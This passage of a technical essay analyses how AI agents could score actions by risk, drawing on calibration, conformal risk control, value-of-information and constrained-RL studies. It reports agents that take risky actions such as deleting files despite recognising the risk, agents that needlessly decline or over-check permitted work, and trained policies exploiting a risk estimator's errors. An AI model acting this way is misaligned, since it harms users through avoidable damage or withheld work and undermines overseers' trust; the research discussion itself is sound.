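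The alternative is to have a language model rate each action. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li et al., 2025) used a model as a safety evaluator that graded proposed actions from 0 to 3 on both the likelihood and the severity of harm. This is a reasonable way to sort actions into safe and unsafe, but S(a) can't use such a grade directly. A likely nuisance and an unlikely disaster may get the same grade, and there is no reason to think the steps between grades represent equal amounts of harm. For S(a), it would be better to ask the evaluator for a probability and a loss in dollars separately.

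Reversibility can be part of the severity estimate. Suppose the server has a backup, and restoring from it costs $40 of staff time and works 95% of the time. Deleting the valuable records then costs 40 + 0.05 × 20,000 = $1,040 on average instead of $20,000. A one-in-a-thousand chance of deleting them adds only $1.04 to the expected loss, so the $8 check is no longer worth it. The agent may therefore need to know more about the backup than about the folder. It also needs to consider how soon someone would notice the mistake, because the system might overwrite the backup before then.

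### Do models act on the risks they state?

A good estimate of the chance of failure is useful only if it affects the agent's choice. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' confidence affected their choices, using exam questions that a model could answer or skip. A correct answer earned 1 point, skipping earned 0, and a wrong answer lost a number of points stated in the prompt, up to 100. In the notation of S(a), a wrong answer has a failure loss of 1 and the penalty is λ. A model with confidence c has an expected score of c − λ(1 − c) if it answers, so it should answer only if c is at least λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100.

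The models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then decided for the models whether to answer, by applying the threshold to their stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this helped all ten models at penalties of 10 and above. GPT-5-nano's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.688 to −0.004, and Gemini-3-Flash's rose from −0.517 to −0.169. But every model still scored below zero, the score for skipping every question. Wang and colleagues conclude that models can often estimate their uncertainty but fail to use the estimate. On this exam, at least, the stated confidence was also far off, with an ECE between 0.47 and 0.85, so a better decision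 rule could fix only part of the problem.

Tang and colleagues studied agents that use tools rather than answer exam questions. In one example, an agent has to free up space on a nearly full disk and deletes files without checking whether they are important. They built three tests from the same 328 cases. In the first, the model read an abstract description of the situation and the action and judged whether the action was risky. In the second, it judged the full record of what an agent had done. In the third, it took over just before the risky action and chose what to do next. Pass rates were above 98% on the first test, averaged 78.2% on the second and fell to 13.3% on the third.

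The cases came from runs in which agents had already done something risky, so the last figure does not estimate how often agents behave dangerously. The first two figures are also hard to interpret, because the right answer was always "yes, this is risky" and a model that said yes every time would have scored 100%. Still, the drop from the second test to the third is too large to dismiss. Models that could recognise a risky action in a record took similar actions themselves.

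Using the same model as a separate reviewer recovered much of the loss. The reviewer, which also received an abstract summary of the situation, criticised each proposed action and sent risky ones back. For GPT-4o, the pass rate on the third test was 9.1% with an ordinary prompt, 53.6% with a safety prompt and 72.3% with the reviewer. Across eight models, the reviewer raised the average pass rate by 55.3 percentage points over the ordinary prompt. This is a good reason to compute S(a) separately from the process that proposes the action. The models in both studies are no longer the strongest available, although Tang and colleagues found that the gap between recognising risks and avoiding them was no smaller in more capable models.

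### How estimates drift during a task

An agent on a long task needs to revise its estimate as it goes. Lin and colleagues asked agents at every step how likely the whole task was to succeed. Two agents had at most six steps to answer questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining several documents. Another two had at most 50 steps to complete tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household. The table shows the stated chance of success minus the observed rate, in percentage points, so positive numbers mean overconfidence.

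| Agent and task | Tasks completed | Gap early in the run | Gap late in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 72% | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | +30 | +83 |

All four agents were very overconfident late in the run, though the late figure for Gemini comes from only 13 estimates. This is partly because successful runs tend to finish early, so most of the runs still going are in trouble, and the agents didn't lower their estimates of success enough to reflect this.

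Averaging over the whole run hides this drift. For the first agent in the table, isotonic regression reduced the ECE over all steps from 12.5 to 2.8 percentage points but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. A monitor deciding whether to stop the agent would have been most misled late in the run, when stopping it mattered most.

The estimates were also poor at separating good runs from bad ones in ALFWorld. When a successful run is paired with a failed one, the successful run should have the higher estimate well over 50% of the time. It did so 53% of the time for Qwen and only 29% for Llama, so Llama's higher estimates were a sign of failure. A baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far reached 76% and 77%. Recalibration brought Llama's calibration error to nearly zero, but only by turning every forecast into roughly the same 11%. On HotpotQA, by contrast, Gemini's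 estimates ranked runs better than the step count did. The usefulness of an agent's stated confidence therefore has to be measured for each deployment.

In the household runs, the agents' stated confidence in their first mistaken action averaged about 85%. In roughly six out of ten runs with a mistake, the agent got back to a position as close to the goal as before, but at most one in ten went on to complete the task. The mistakes were reversible, but undoing them used up too many of the 50 steps.

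Multiplying the confidence in each step doesn't necessarily give the chance that the whole task succeeds, even if each confidence is perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues give the example of two steps that each succeed with probability 1/2. If both steps need the same coin to land heads, the task succeeds half the time. If one needs heads and the other needs tails, it never succeeds. The product is 1/4 in both cases.

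### Probabilities for averages, sets for guarantees

The kind of estimate an agent needs depends on its goal. Calibrated probabilities suit an agent that maximises expected utility. If it treats them as correct and picks the action with the highest expected utility, no other way of turning the same forecasts into actions does better on average. This is because events forecast at 10%, for example, happen 10% of the time, so the average utility the agent computes is the average it gets.

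*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) shows that the right input for a risk-averse agent is a *prediction set*, a list of possible outcomes that contains the true one with a stated probability. The agent wants a level of utility that it will reach with a probability of at least, say, 99%, and wants this level to be as high as possible on average. For each action, it finds the worst result over the outcomes in the set, then picks the action whose worst result is best. Although a set is much cruder than a full probability distribution, the paper proves that with well-chosen sets, an agent using this rule does as well as one that has the same goal and knows the whole distribution.

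There is a 97% chance that the folder is disposable, a 2.9% chance that deleting it causes an ordinary error and a 0.1% chance that it holds valuable records. If the set may miss the truth 5% of the time, it can contain only "disposable", and the agent deletes the folder. If it may miss only 1% of the time, it must also include the ordinary error. Deleting could then cost $50, so the agent leaves the folder alone. The set still excludes the valuable records, so the agent would make the same choice whether they were worth $20,000 or $20 million. The agent's choice depends on how often results fall below the guaranteed level but not on how far below. Kiyani and colleagues note that they leave aside other risk measures such as CVaR, which does depend on the size of the worst losses.

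Their algorithm builds the sets by taking the probabilities from any existing model and adjusting one number on held-out outcomes. The coverage guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the sets are then less useful and the agent gives up utility. However, the guarantee is an average over all cases. The best sets allow more misses where caution would lose more utility, so 99% coverage overall can mean much less than 99% for one dangerous kind of action. A separate guarantee for each kind is possible in principle, but each needs enough data of its own.

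### What conformal risk control guarantees

Conformal risk control limits the expected loss directly, which makes it closer to the second term of S(a). It starts with a range of settings ordered by caution, for example the estimated risk above which an agent must ask before acting. The developer computes the loss that each setting would have caused in n past cases, L₁ to Lₙ, and picks the least cautious setting for which

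(L₁ + … + Lₙ + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α

Here B is the largest possible loss and α is the risk budget, the limit on expected loss. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that the expected loss in the next case is then at most α. The formula counts the next case as having the worst possible loss, B. If the past cases and the next one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, the next case has the same expected loss as the others, so a limit on the average loss across all n + 1 cases also applies to it.

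This protection requires many past examples when the possible loss is severe. Suppose a deletion can lose at most $20,000 and the developer wants to keep the expected loss to $10 or less. Then B/(n + 1) must be at most 10, so the developer needs at least 1,999 past deletions. That number is enough only if the chosen setting would have prevented every loss among them. With fewer, the method falls back on the most cautious setting.

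The guarantee also assumes that this fallback, the most cautious setting, keeps the loss within α in every case. In the folder example, always declining meets this assumption if a full disk is harmless. If a full disk would crash the server, there may be no setting that is safe enough, in which case the guarantee doesn't apply.

The theorem also requires that more caution never increases the loss. This fails if, say, asking for approval delays an urgent security fix. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that the expected loss can then exceed α by order √(log m/n), where m is the number of settings considered. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the original guarantee follows from a more general property called stability, which roughly means that adding or removing one case has little effect on the loss of the chosen setting. Ordering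 settings by caution is one way to get stability, so other stable procedures can have guarantees too.

Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail for agents. A new kind of server, an updated model or an attacker who studies the threshold makes the next case different from past ones, and each step within a task depends on the steps before it. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) identifies the reliance on exchangeability as a practical limitation of the standard method. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that, even when exchangeability holds, the expectation is taken over the past data as well as the next case. A developer whose 1,999 deletions went unusually well by chance can therefore end up with a setting whose true expected loss is above $10.

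### The optimizer's curse

An agent compares several actions and picks the one with the highest estimated value. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the chosen action then turns out worse than estimated on average, even if the estimate for each action is unbiased. The highest estimate is usually high partly because of a favourable error.

When actions have equal true value and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking action is overrated on average by about 0.85 with three actions, 1.54 with ten and 2 with thirty. The effect weakens when some actions are better than others. With three actions whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54, and at three standard deviations it is 0.07. These two figures come from a correction by Smith and Winkler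 (2007). A simulation error in the original paper had made the effect look smaller, giving 0.22 instead of 0.54.

Choosing the action with the highest S(a) favours actions whose risk the agent has underestimated. Suppose an agent can choose among ten scripts that would each do the same job, worth $100. Each has a true 5% chance of failing and causing a $1,000 loss, so its true score is 100 − 50 = $50 (with λ = 1 and no other terms). If the agent's risk estimates have a standard error of 2 percentage points, the lowest of the ten will be about 5 − 1.54 × 2 = 1.9%. The agent then expects a score of about $81 from a script that is worth $50, and it may skip a worthwhile check or question. This error grows in proportion to the loss, so the highest score depends more on estimation error when the possible failure is more severe.

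Smith and Winkler recommend *shrinking* the estimates, which means moving each one toward what was plausible before the analysis. If true failure chances are normally distributed around 5%, with standard deviation τ, and the estimation error has standard deviation σ, the corrected estimate is

5% + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (estimate − 5%)

With τ = 1 and σ = 2 percentage points, the fraction is 0.2, and an estimate of 1.9% becomes about 4.4%. This correction removes the average disappointment if τ and σ are right. If all the estimates are equally noisy and are adjusted toward the same average, the correction doesn't change which script ranks first, but it can change whether running that script is better than declining. It can change the ranking when some estimates are less noisy than others. A script with a long record and a known failure rate of 3% stays at 3%, so it now ranks ahead of the script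 first estimated at 1.9%.

Recalibration on held-out outcomes has much the same effect. In the example, scripts with an estimate of 1.9% would fail about 4.4% of the time, and a developer with enough outcomes could measure this without knowing τ or σ. Someone choosing by the estimate needs it to be calibrated, which concerns the average outcome for a given estimate. Unbiasedness concerns the average estimate for a given true risk, so an estimate can be unbiased for every script and still be miscalibrated.

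When outcomes are scarce, the correction depends on the initial assumptions. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, address the same problem in online experiments at Meta, where one experiment is used both to pick a change and to measure its effect. They warn that such corrections are sensitive to the assumed distribution of true effects, arguably more so after selection, and they propose shrinking each experiment's estimate by a separate amount. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that predicting the chosen option's value accurately calls for a different correction than minimizing the loss from choosing the wrong option.

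### Training a policy against the risk estimate

Training makes the selection much stronger. When a policy is trained to earn a high S(a), and a learned risk estimator supplies the expected loss, training in effect searches an enormous number of possible actions for those with high scores. If the estimator's errors are independent and normal, the highest-scoring of a thousand equally good actions is overrated by about 3.2 standard deviations, and the highest-scoring of a million by about 4.9. A real estimator's errors are also unlikely to be independent. It may misjudge a whole class of actions of which it saw few examples, and training can steer the policy into that class.

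An estimator calibrated beforehand can still overestimate the benefit of the action chosen with it. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the model is accurate, stable and calibrated, the data come from randomly assigned treatments, and separate samples are used to choose and evaluate the treatment. The model still predicts a large benefit for the chosen treatment, although the actual benefit is zero. The optimiser picked a treatment from a region with little data, where the model was badly wrong, while the usual accuracy measures mostly reflected regions with plenty of data. The example is artificial, but the paper argues that ordinary methods such as linear regression make similar errors when there are many variables.

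After training changes an agent's policy, a risk estimator that was well calibrated on the old policy's actions can be badly wrong about the new policy's actions. Shrinkage fitted to the old actions is then too weak, and conformal guarantees no longer hold because the new actions aren't exchangeable with the old ones. The developer has to collect outcomes from the trained policy, preferably in a simulation, and refit the estimator after each round of training. Limiting how much the policy can change in one round keeps it closer to actions with known outcomes. A second risk estimator that isn't used in training can also show where the policy has exploited errors in the first, provided that the two don't share those errors.

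## When is a check, a question or a refusal worth its cost?

A check or a question is worthwhile only if its result could change what the agent does and the expected gain from that change exceeds the utility lost by checking or asking. Declining makes sense when acting and checking both have lower expected utility than leaving the task undone. An agent with reasonable estimates of its chance of failure can apply these rules with simple arithmetic. Under these rules, the agent should decline without checking if the possible loss is large enough and the only available check is unreliable, though this may seem odd.

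### Declining without a check

Suppose first that the agent can only act or decline. C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) analyses this choice for pattern-recognition systems that may refuse to classify an unclear input. If a wrong action has a loss of L, a right one has no loss and declining has a loss of d, then acting has an expected loss of p·L, where p is the probability of being wrong. *Chow's rule* is to decline if p is greater than d/L.

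With a d of 10, the agent should decline an action that could lose 100 if its chance of being wrong is above 10%. If the action could lose 1,000, the limit is 1%, so no single level of confidence is high enough for every action. The exam threshold of λ/(1 + λ) that Wang and colleagues applied to their models' answers is the same rule, since compared with a right answer, skipping a question loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1 + λ points.

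### The value of information

Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) covers the case where the agent can gather information before acting. For each possible result of a check, the agent finds the best action given that result. It averages the scores of these actions, then subtracts the score of the best action without the check. The difference is the *value of information*, and the agent should run the check only if this value exceeds the check's cost.

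In the folder example, the $8 check catches 90% of failures and never raises a false alarm, so it raises an alarm with probability 0.027. After an alarm, deleting the folder has an expected loss of $715 and no benefit, so the agent leaves the folder alone. This makes the check worth 0.027 × 715 = $19.31, the same saving as before. The check would be worth nothing if the agent were going to delete the folder whatever the result.

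It may seem simpler to score a check by how far it lowers the expected loss of the proposed action. But *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* proves that such a score is never positive. Let P(z) be the probability that the world is in state z, and L(a, z) the loss from action a in that state. The check gives result o with probability P(o | z). Averaged over the results, the expected loss of a after the check is

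Σₒ P(o) · Σ_z P(z | o)·L(a, z)

By Bayes' rule, P(o)·P(z | o) = P(z)·P(o | z), so this equals

Σ_z P(z)·L(a, z) · Σₒ P(o | z)

In every state, the probabilities of the possible results sum to 1, so the last factor drops out and leaves the expected loss before the check. The supposed gain is therefore zero, and subtracting the cost of checking gives a score of −μ·C, so an agent that checks only when this score is positive never checks.

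In the folder example, an alarm raises the expected loss of deleting from $21.45 to $715, and a clean result lowers it to about $2.20. Weighted by their probabilities, 0.027 and 0.973, these still average $21.45, so the check reduces the agent's losses only because the agent stops after an alarm.

The proof applies only to checks that don't change the world. Making a backup changes it, so a developer can score a backup by the loss it prevents.

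An agent can also follow Howard's principle without numbers. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), the agent lists unresolved questions whose answers could change its intended action or that action's target or arguments. It then looks up the answers in batches of up to three. Every lookup, including a failed one, counts against a budget.

### When to act, check or decline

Suppose an agent has to ship a parcel to an address it stored sixty days ago. It can send routine printed documents without checking the address, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* uses this example to argue that the memory alone doesn't determine whether to check it, because the memory is the same in both cases.

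Suppose the address has a 10% chance of being wrong. The agent can run one check, which costs 1 and is right 90% of the time. Declining costs 10. The check confirms the address with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, in which case the address is wrong with probability 0.01/0.82, or about 1.2%. The check contradicts the address with probability 0.18, in which case the address is wrong with probability 0.09/0.18, or 50%.

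Acting straight away has an expected cost of 0.1·L. If the agent checks, it ships after a confirmation and declines after a contradiction, at a total expected cost of

1 + 0.82 × 0.0122·L + 0.18 × 10 = 2.8 + 0.01·L

Checking beats acting if 2.8 + 0.01·L is less than 0.1·L, which holds when L is above about 31. It beats declining if 2.8 + 0.01·L is less than 10, which holds when L is below 720.

| Loss if the address is wrong | Act | Check first | Decline | Best choice |
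|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 10 | Act |
| 25 | 2.5 | 3.05 | 10 | Act |
| 50 | 5 | 3.3 | 10 | Check |
| 500 | 50 | 7.8 | 10 | Check |
| 750 | 75 | 10.3 | 10 | Decline |
| 1,000 | 100 | 11 | 10 | Decline |

Below a loss of 20, the check has no value because the agent would ship whatever the result. Even with a 50% chance of a wrong address, shipping is better than declining. Between 20 and 31, the result could change the decision, but the improvement is smaller than the check's cost of 1.

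The check is also not worth running when a wrong address would cause a large enough loss. An address that has passed the check still has a 1.2% chance of being wrong, so with a loss of 1,000, the expected loss from shipping is about 12. That is more than the cost of declining, so the agent would decline whatever the check found. The same is true of any loss above 820. Between 720 and 820, a confirmation would justify shipping, but by too small a margin to cover the cost of the check.

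Declining is best for large losses because the check is unreliable. If the check were right 99% of the time, checking would be best up to a loss of 7,920. With a perfect check, the expected cost would be 2 however large the loss (1 for the check, plus 1 for the 10% chance of having to decline), so the agent would never decline without checking first. Building a better check may therefore be the most useful response to a very large loss.

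A second check also helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. At a loss of 1,000, two confirmations reduce the chance of a wrong address to about 0.14%. If the agent plans to use both checks and decline after any contradiction, its expected loss is 5.52, compared with 10 for declining immediately and 11 for using one check. An agent that evaluates checks one at a time would miss this plan because the first check looks worthless on its own.

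### Tests of AMV-Guard

The same paper describes AMV-Guard, a program that applies these calculations to the actions an agent proposes. It identifies the stored facts that an action relies on, estimates how likely each is to be wrong, and runs the check with the highest value of information. It recalculates after each result. If no single check is worth running, it evaluates pairs of checks. On development data, evaluating pairs raised the share of safe actions that AMV-Guard allowed from 17% to 100%.

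The main test used ToolSandbox, a simulated environment with tools for sending messages and changing phone settings. An agent stored facts during one session. In most cases the researchers then secretly changed something, such as a contact's number, before the agent first acted on its memory. A smaller test used AppWorld, which simulates a person's apps. Each of its 100 tasks ran once with accurate memories and once with outdated ones.

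In the table, *coverage* is the share of cases in which the agent carried out an action the rule approved. "Harmful actions approved" covers cases where the rule could have prevented the harm. "All harm" also includes harm from bad plans or misunderstood requests.

| Environment and rule | Harmful actions approved | All harm | Tasks completed | Coverage | Checking cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
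| ToolSandbox, always act | 66.7% | 68.8% | 68.2% | 100% | 0 |
| ToolSandbox, check everything | 23.7% | 28.0% | 74.6% | 62.7% | 1.98 |
| ToolSandbox, checks chosen in advance | 0% | 6.8% | 72.3% | 38.8% | 1.84 |
| ToolSandbox, AMV-Guard | 0% | 7.0% | 73.9% | 44.2% | 1.22 |
| AppWorld, always act | 19.0% | 19.5% | 35.5% | 100% | 0 |
| AppWorld, check everything | 6.3% | 8.5% | 11.0% | 37.4% | 5.60 |
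| AppWorld, checks chosen in advance | 8.4% | 10.5% | 30.5% | 59.5% | 2.66 |
| AppWorld, AMV-Guard | 7.9% | 10.0% | 28.0% | 57.4% | 2.09 |

On ToolSandbox, AMV-Guard had a third lower cost than choosing checks in advance, and it approved no harmful actions. The rule that checked everything still approved many harmful ones, partly because it acted on unreliable checks without weighing the remaining loss. With AMV-Guard, the agent still did harm in 7% of episodes, so a 0% rate of harmful approvals doesn't mean the agent was safe. A gate that tests whether the facts behind an action are true can't catch an action that is the wrong choice even when those facts are true.

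The AppWorld results are less encouraging. Compared with always acting, AMV-Guard prevented harm in 9.5 of every 100 episodes but completed 7.5 fewer tasks. Ignoring the resources the checks use, it was worth using only if the harm from a harmful action is more than about 0.8 times the benefit of a finished task. Losing $20,000 easily meets that threshold, but misfiling a note may not. AMV-Guard also blocked almost 30% of the safe actions. All these figures are imprecise because there were only 100 tasks.

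Another experiment varied only the size of the loss, keeping the action and memories the same. AMV-Guard ran checks in 0% of cases with low losses, 15.8% with medium losses and 62.8% with high losses. When losses were high, it let no harmful actions through, while a version that ignored the loss let them through in 64.2% of cases. When losses were medium, both versions let them through in 64.2% of cases.

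### Giving the model the probabilities

AMV-Guard calculates the value of a check outside the language model. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) instead puts estimated probabilities in the prompt and lets the model reason about whether to look further.

In the simplest test, a prize is in one of three boxes. The agent can guess a box or open one to check, but each check multiplies the final reward by a discount γ. The best policy is to check the most likely box until one box's probability exceeds γ, then guess that box. If the probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%, guessing immediately earns 0.6 on average. Checking first earns about 0.74 if γ is 0.8, but only 0.45 if γ is 0.5.

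Qwen3-8B, a small model, followed the best policy in 23% of cases when the prompt left out the probabilities and in 94% when it included them. With its reasoning mode off, the model followed the best policy in only 20% of cases, even with the probabilities. It could evidently do the calculation, but it needed both the probabilities and its reasoning mode.

The gains were smaller on more realistic tasks. In one, the model answered factual questions and could first retrieve a document, at a discount between 0.1 and 0.65. Retrieval raised accuracy to about 58%, so at a discount of 0.5 it was worthwhile only if the model had less than about a 29% chance of answering correctly without it. The model's stated confidence was far too inaccurate for this comparison, so Ding and colleagues first recalibrated it with isotonic regression. Including the recalibrated confidence in the prompt raised the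 average reward from 0.283 to 0.293.

In the other task, the model had to write code to read a file of unknown format. It could test its assumptions about the format first or run the code straight away. After reinforcement learning alone, the model always tested first, even when tests cost more than running the code. When the training prompts included format probabilities, the model adapted to the costs, though its average reward was only slightly higher, at 0.268 against 0.259.

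In all these tasks a wrong answer earned nothing, so the results don't show how a model would use probabilities when a mistake could destroy something. When AMV-Guard's developers, a rival group, adapted Calibrate-Then-Act to ToolSandbox, it made very few checks and approved harmful actions in 63.6% of cases. But Calibrate-Then-Act wasn't designed for that task.

### Looking for evidence against an action

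The value of a check depends on how often wrong actions pass it. Suppose 10% of actions are wrong, and every right action passes the check. If 80% of wrong actions also pass, passing the check only lowers an action's chance of being wrong from 10% to 8.2%. If 20% of wrong actions pass, the chance falls to 2.2%.

*Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) argues that many checks are of the first kind because they look for evidence that an action is right. In the paper's example, an agent has to split a dinner bill among the people who attended. It can confirm the bill total and the guest list on the invitation, and still miss a message from a guest who cancelled.

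The BlackSwan method makes the model look for evidence against its own proposed action. Before any action that changes something, the model writes down what the action should achieve and lists specific ways it could be wrong. It then looks for evidence of these errors, using steps that change nothing. If it confirms any of them, it withholds the action and drafts another.

On AppWorld's harder tasks, an agent using Qwen3.5-27B completed 58.4% without verification and 84.7% with BlackSwan. ACCORD, a method that looks for evidence supporting an action, reached 69.8% according to its developers and 63.5% in Oh and colleagues' reimplementation. Another experiment, run with the model's reasoning mode off, varied the direction of the search separately from the written list.

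| What the model looks for | List written before testing | No written list |
|---|---|---|
| Ways the action could be wrong | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| Conditions the action requires | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Looking for faults helped only if the model committed to a list of them before assessing any. This is probably because a model that raises and settles doubts at the same time tends to raise the ones it can easily dismiss.

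BlackSwan raised task completion on AppWorld, whereas AMV-Guard lowered it. The tasks and models differed, but one reason may be that BlackSwan uses what it finds to write a better action. In the parcel example, if a contradiction led to a corrected shipment with an expected cost of 3 instead of a refusal costing 10, checking would become worthwhile at a loss of about 17 rather than about 31.

However, BlackSwan has no rule for deciding when a check is worthwhile. It tests every action that changes something, and on three of the four models, it used 1.5 to 9.4 times as much computing as the unverified agent. It also carries out an action if a suspicion remains unresolved. This is reasonable for a calendar entry, but Chow's rule would often favour declining a large, irreversible transfer.

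### Choosing a question and pricing it

An agent can get some information only by asking a person. SAGE-Agent, described in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur et al., 2025), lists the tool calls that a request could mean and gives each a probability. The value of a question is how much the answer would raise the probability of the most likely call, on average. If a user asks the agent to call "Alex from work" and only one Alex has a work number, the question "Which Alex?" has no value.

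SAGE-Agent subtracts a penalty from this value for each earlier question about the same detail. With GPT-4o on ambiguous requests, it got 59.7% of tool calls fully right and asked 1.39 questions per task, while the best of the other methods got 55.7% right and asked 2.56. SAGE-Agent asked 1.08 questions per task even when the request contained everything necessary. This may be partly because the first question about any detail carries no penalty.

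The calculation also leaves out severity. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a payment receipt to "Maya", and there are two Mayas and two possible file formats. Each of the four combinations has probability 1/4. Asking about either the recipient or the format raises the highest probability to 1/2, so SAGE-Agent values the two questions equally, even if sending the receipt to the wrong Maya would reveal someone's bank details. To compute S(a), the agent would multiply each probability by the loss it could prevent.

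*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method that values a question by its effect on the result. For each of several things the user might want, REVOIR simulates the user's answer and estimates how good its best action would then be. It asks only if the average of these estimates, minus a penalty for the question and answer, is higher than the estimate for acting now. On simulated household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions.

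In another test, the simulated user could correct an answer after the agent gave it. REVOIR then asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total, while every other method needed more. A question before acting is less useful if a mistake is easy to correct, so the agent should save most of its questions for actions that nobody can undo. An answer can also help less if it arrives late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), the success rate on one set of tasks was 100% when a missing input arrived a tenth of the way through the run and 75% when it arrived nine-tenths of the way through.

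These systems measure interaction cost crudely. SAGE-Agent counts repeated questions. REVOIR counts words in its question-answering tests. A message has no cost up to a set length, such as 100 words for the agent and 50 for the user, and the cost then rises steadily to 1 at twice that length. Neither measure captures the time it takes to find the answer or return to interrupted work. A yes-or-no question about a folder is short, but the owner may have to look through old files for half an hour to answer it.

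Counting questions or words also leaves out the effect of asking too often. If a person has stopped reading and approves everything, her answer can't change the decision, so by Howard's rule the request is worth nothing. Suppose an agent asks for approval 100 times a day, five of the actions are harmful, and the person has time to read 20 requests. If she picks them at random, she catches one harmful action on average. If the agent asks only about the 20 riskiest actions and these include four of the harmful ones, she can catch all four. An accurate C(a) would include how much each unnecessary request reduces the value of the others.

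Neither study measured how quickly real people stop reading, because language models played the users in both. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR with an "inattentive" simulated user, but describe trials with real people as a next step.

### What declining costs

The thresholds in the parcel example depend heavily on the cost of declining. If this cost is 100 instead of 10, the agent acts when the possible loss is up to about 211, checks when it is between that and 8,100, and declines when it is higher. If the cost is 1, checking is never worthwhile, and the agent declines anything with a possible loss above 10. If the cost is zero, the agent declines every action that could cause a loss, like the agent that never deleted the folder because its rule left out the lost benefit. It also has no reason to check whether its refusals are necessary.

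Leaving a task undone loses its benefit and may cause harm. This loss varies from task to task and is smaller if a person can do the task later. The loss from refusing to install an urgent security update may be thousands of times the loss from refusing to tidy a folder, so an agent that uses one figure for both will be too cautious about the update or too bold with the folder. In the ToolSandbox test, AMV-Guard used a single abstention cost of 1, which its developers chose by trying different settings and giving priority to safety.

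Needless refusal is also easy to miss in test results, because an agent that declines everything does no harm and runs no checks. This is why *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* reports coverage beside every measure of harm. At the stricter settings tested, AMV-Guard approved no harmful actions, but its coverage ranged from 46.5% to zero.

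## Why treat rare, severe losses separately from expected loss?

Suppose one action has a 20% chance of losing $100 and another has a 0.1% chance of losing $20,000. Both have an expected loss of $20, but many people would worry more about the second. They might say that an average can obscure terrible cases, that some losses can't be recovered from, that failures can share a cause, or that nobody could absorb or compensate so large a loss. Most of these are reasons to measure the loss better. The strongest reason for a separate calculation is that failures can share a cause, because a score for one action can't reflect whether others would fail with it.

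If an agent takes the first action 1,000 times and the results are independent, the total loss falls between about $17,500 and $22,500 in 95% of cases. If it takes the second action 1,000 times instead, it has a 37% chance of losing nothing, a 37% chance of losing $20,000 and a 26% chance of losing $40,000 or more.

### An average can hide the worst cases

A limit on average loss can still allow some severe losses. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy whose loss may average at most 25 per episode. In 90 of 100 episodes it has no loss, but in the other ten it has a loss of 100, four times the limit. The average is only 10, so training methods that raise the penalty only when the average exceeds the limit wouldn't react.

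Tetteh and Fleming tested how often this happens in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. In the navigation tasks, a robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push objects while avoiding hazards, and each violation adds to a total for the episode, which lasts up to 1,000 steps. They trained policies with five standard methods that limit the average total, with the limit set at 25. They then ran each policy for 100 episodes and averaged the ten highest totals. Across three navigation tasks, this average was 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit.

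However, most of these policies also had average costs above the limit, so the average alone was sufficient warning. The table shows selected main results, including those for OQ-SAC, Tetteh and Fleming's method, which penalises predicted tail costs. Return measures success at the task and is comparable only within a task.

| Method and task | Return | Average cost | Average cost of the worst 10% |
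|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian, PointGoal1 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| CPO, PointGoal1 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, PointGoal2 | 0 | 51 | 455 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, PointPush1 | 0 | 8 | 76 |
| OQ-SAC, PointPush1 | −0.1 | 20 | 204 |
| OQ-SAC, HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 0 |

CPO on PointGoal1 and both methods on PointPush1 were the only cases in the main results that were safe on average but unsafe in the tail. In all three, the robot achieved little or nothing, which would probably have been enough for a developer to reject these policies.

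Tetteh and Fleming then tried to control the tail with four types of stricter constraint. Feasibility gating lets a policy pursue reward only in states from which a learned model predicts it can stay safe. Budget as state includes the policy's remaining budget in its input, and replaces the reward with a penalty once the policy exceeds that budget. A tail-driven Lagrangian adjusts the penalty using the costs of the last ten episodes instead of a long-run average. A per-state quantile critic predicts a range of future costs for each action in each state and penalises the worst of them.

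All four families failed on PointGoal1. As the penalties became stronger, the return fell toward zero, but the worst-tenth cost stayed above about 130 and often rose. The two families that penalise the tail directly also failed on PointButton1, where the worst-tenth cost stayed between 200 and 420.

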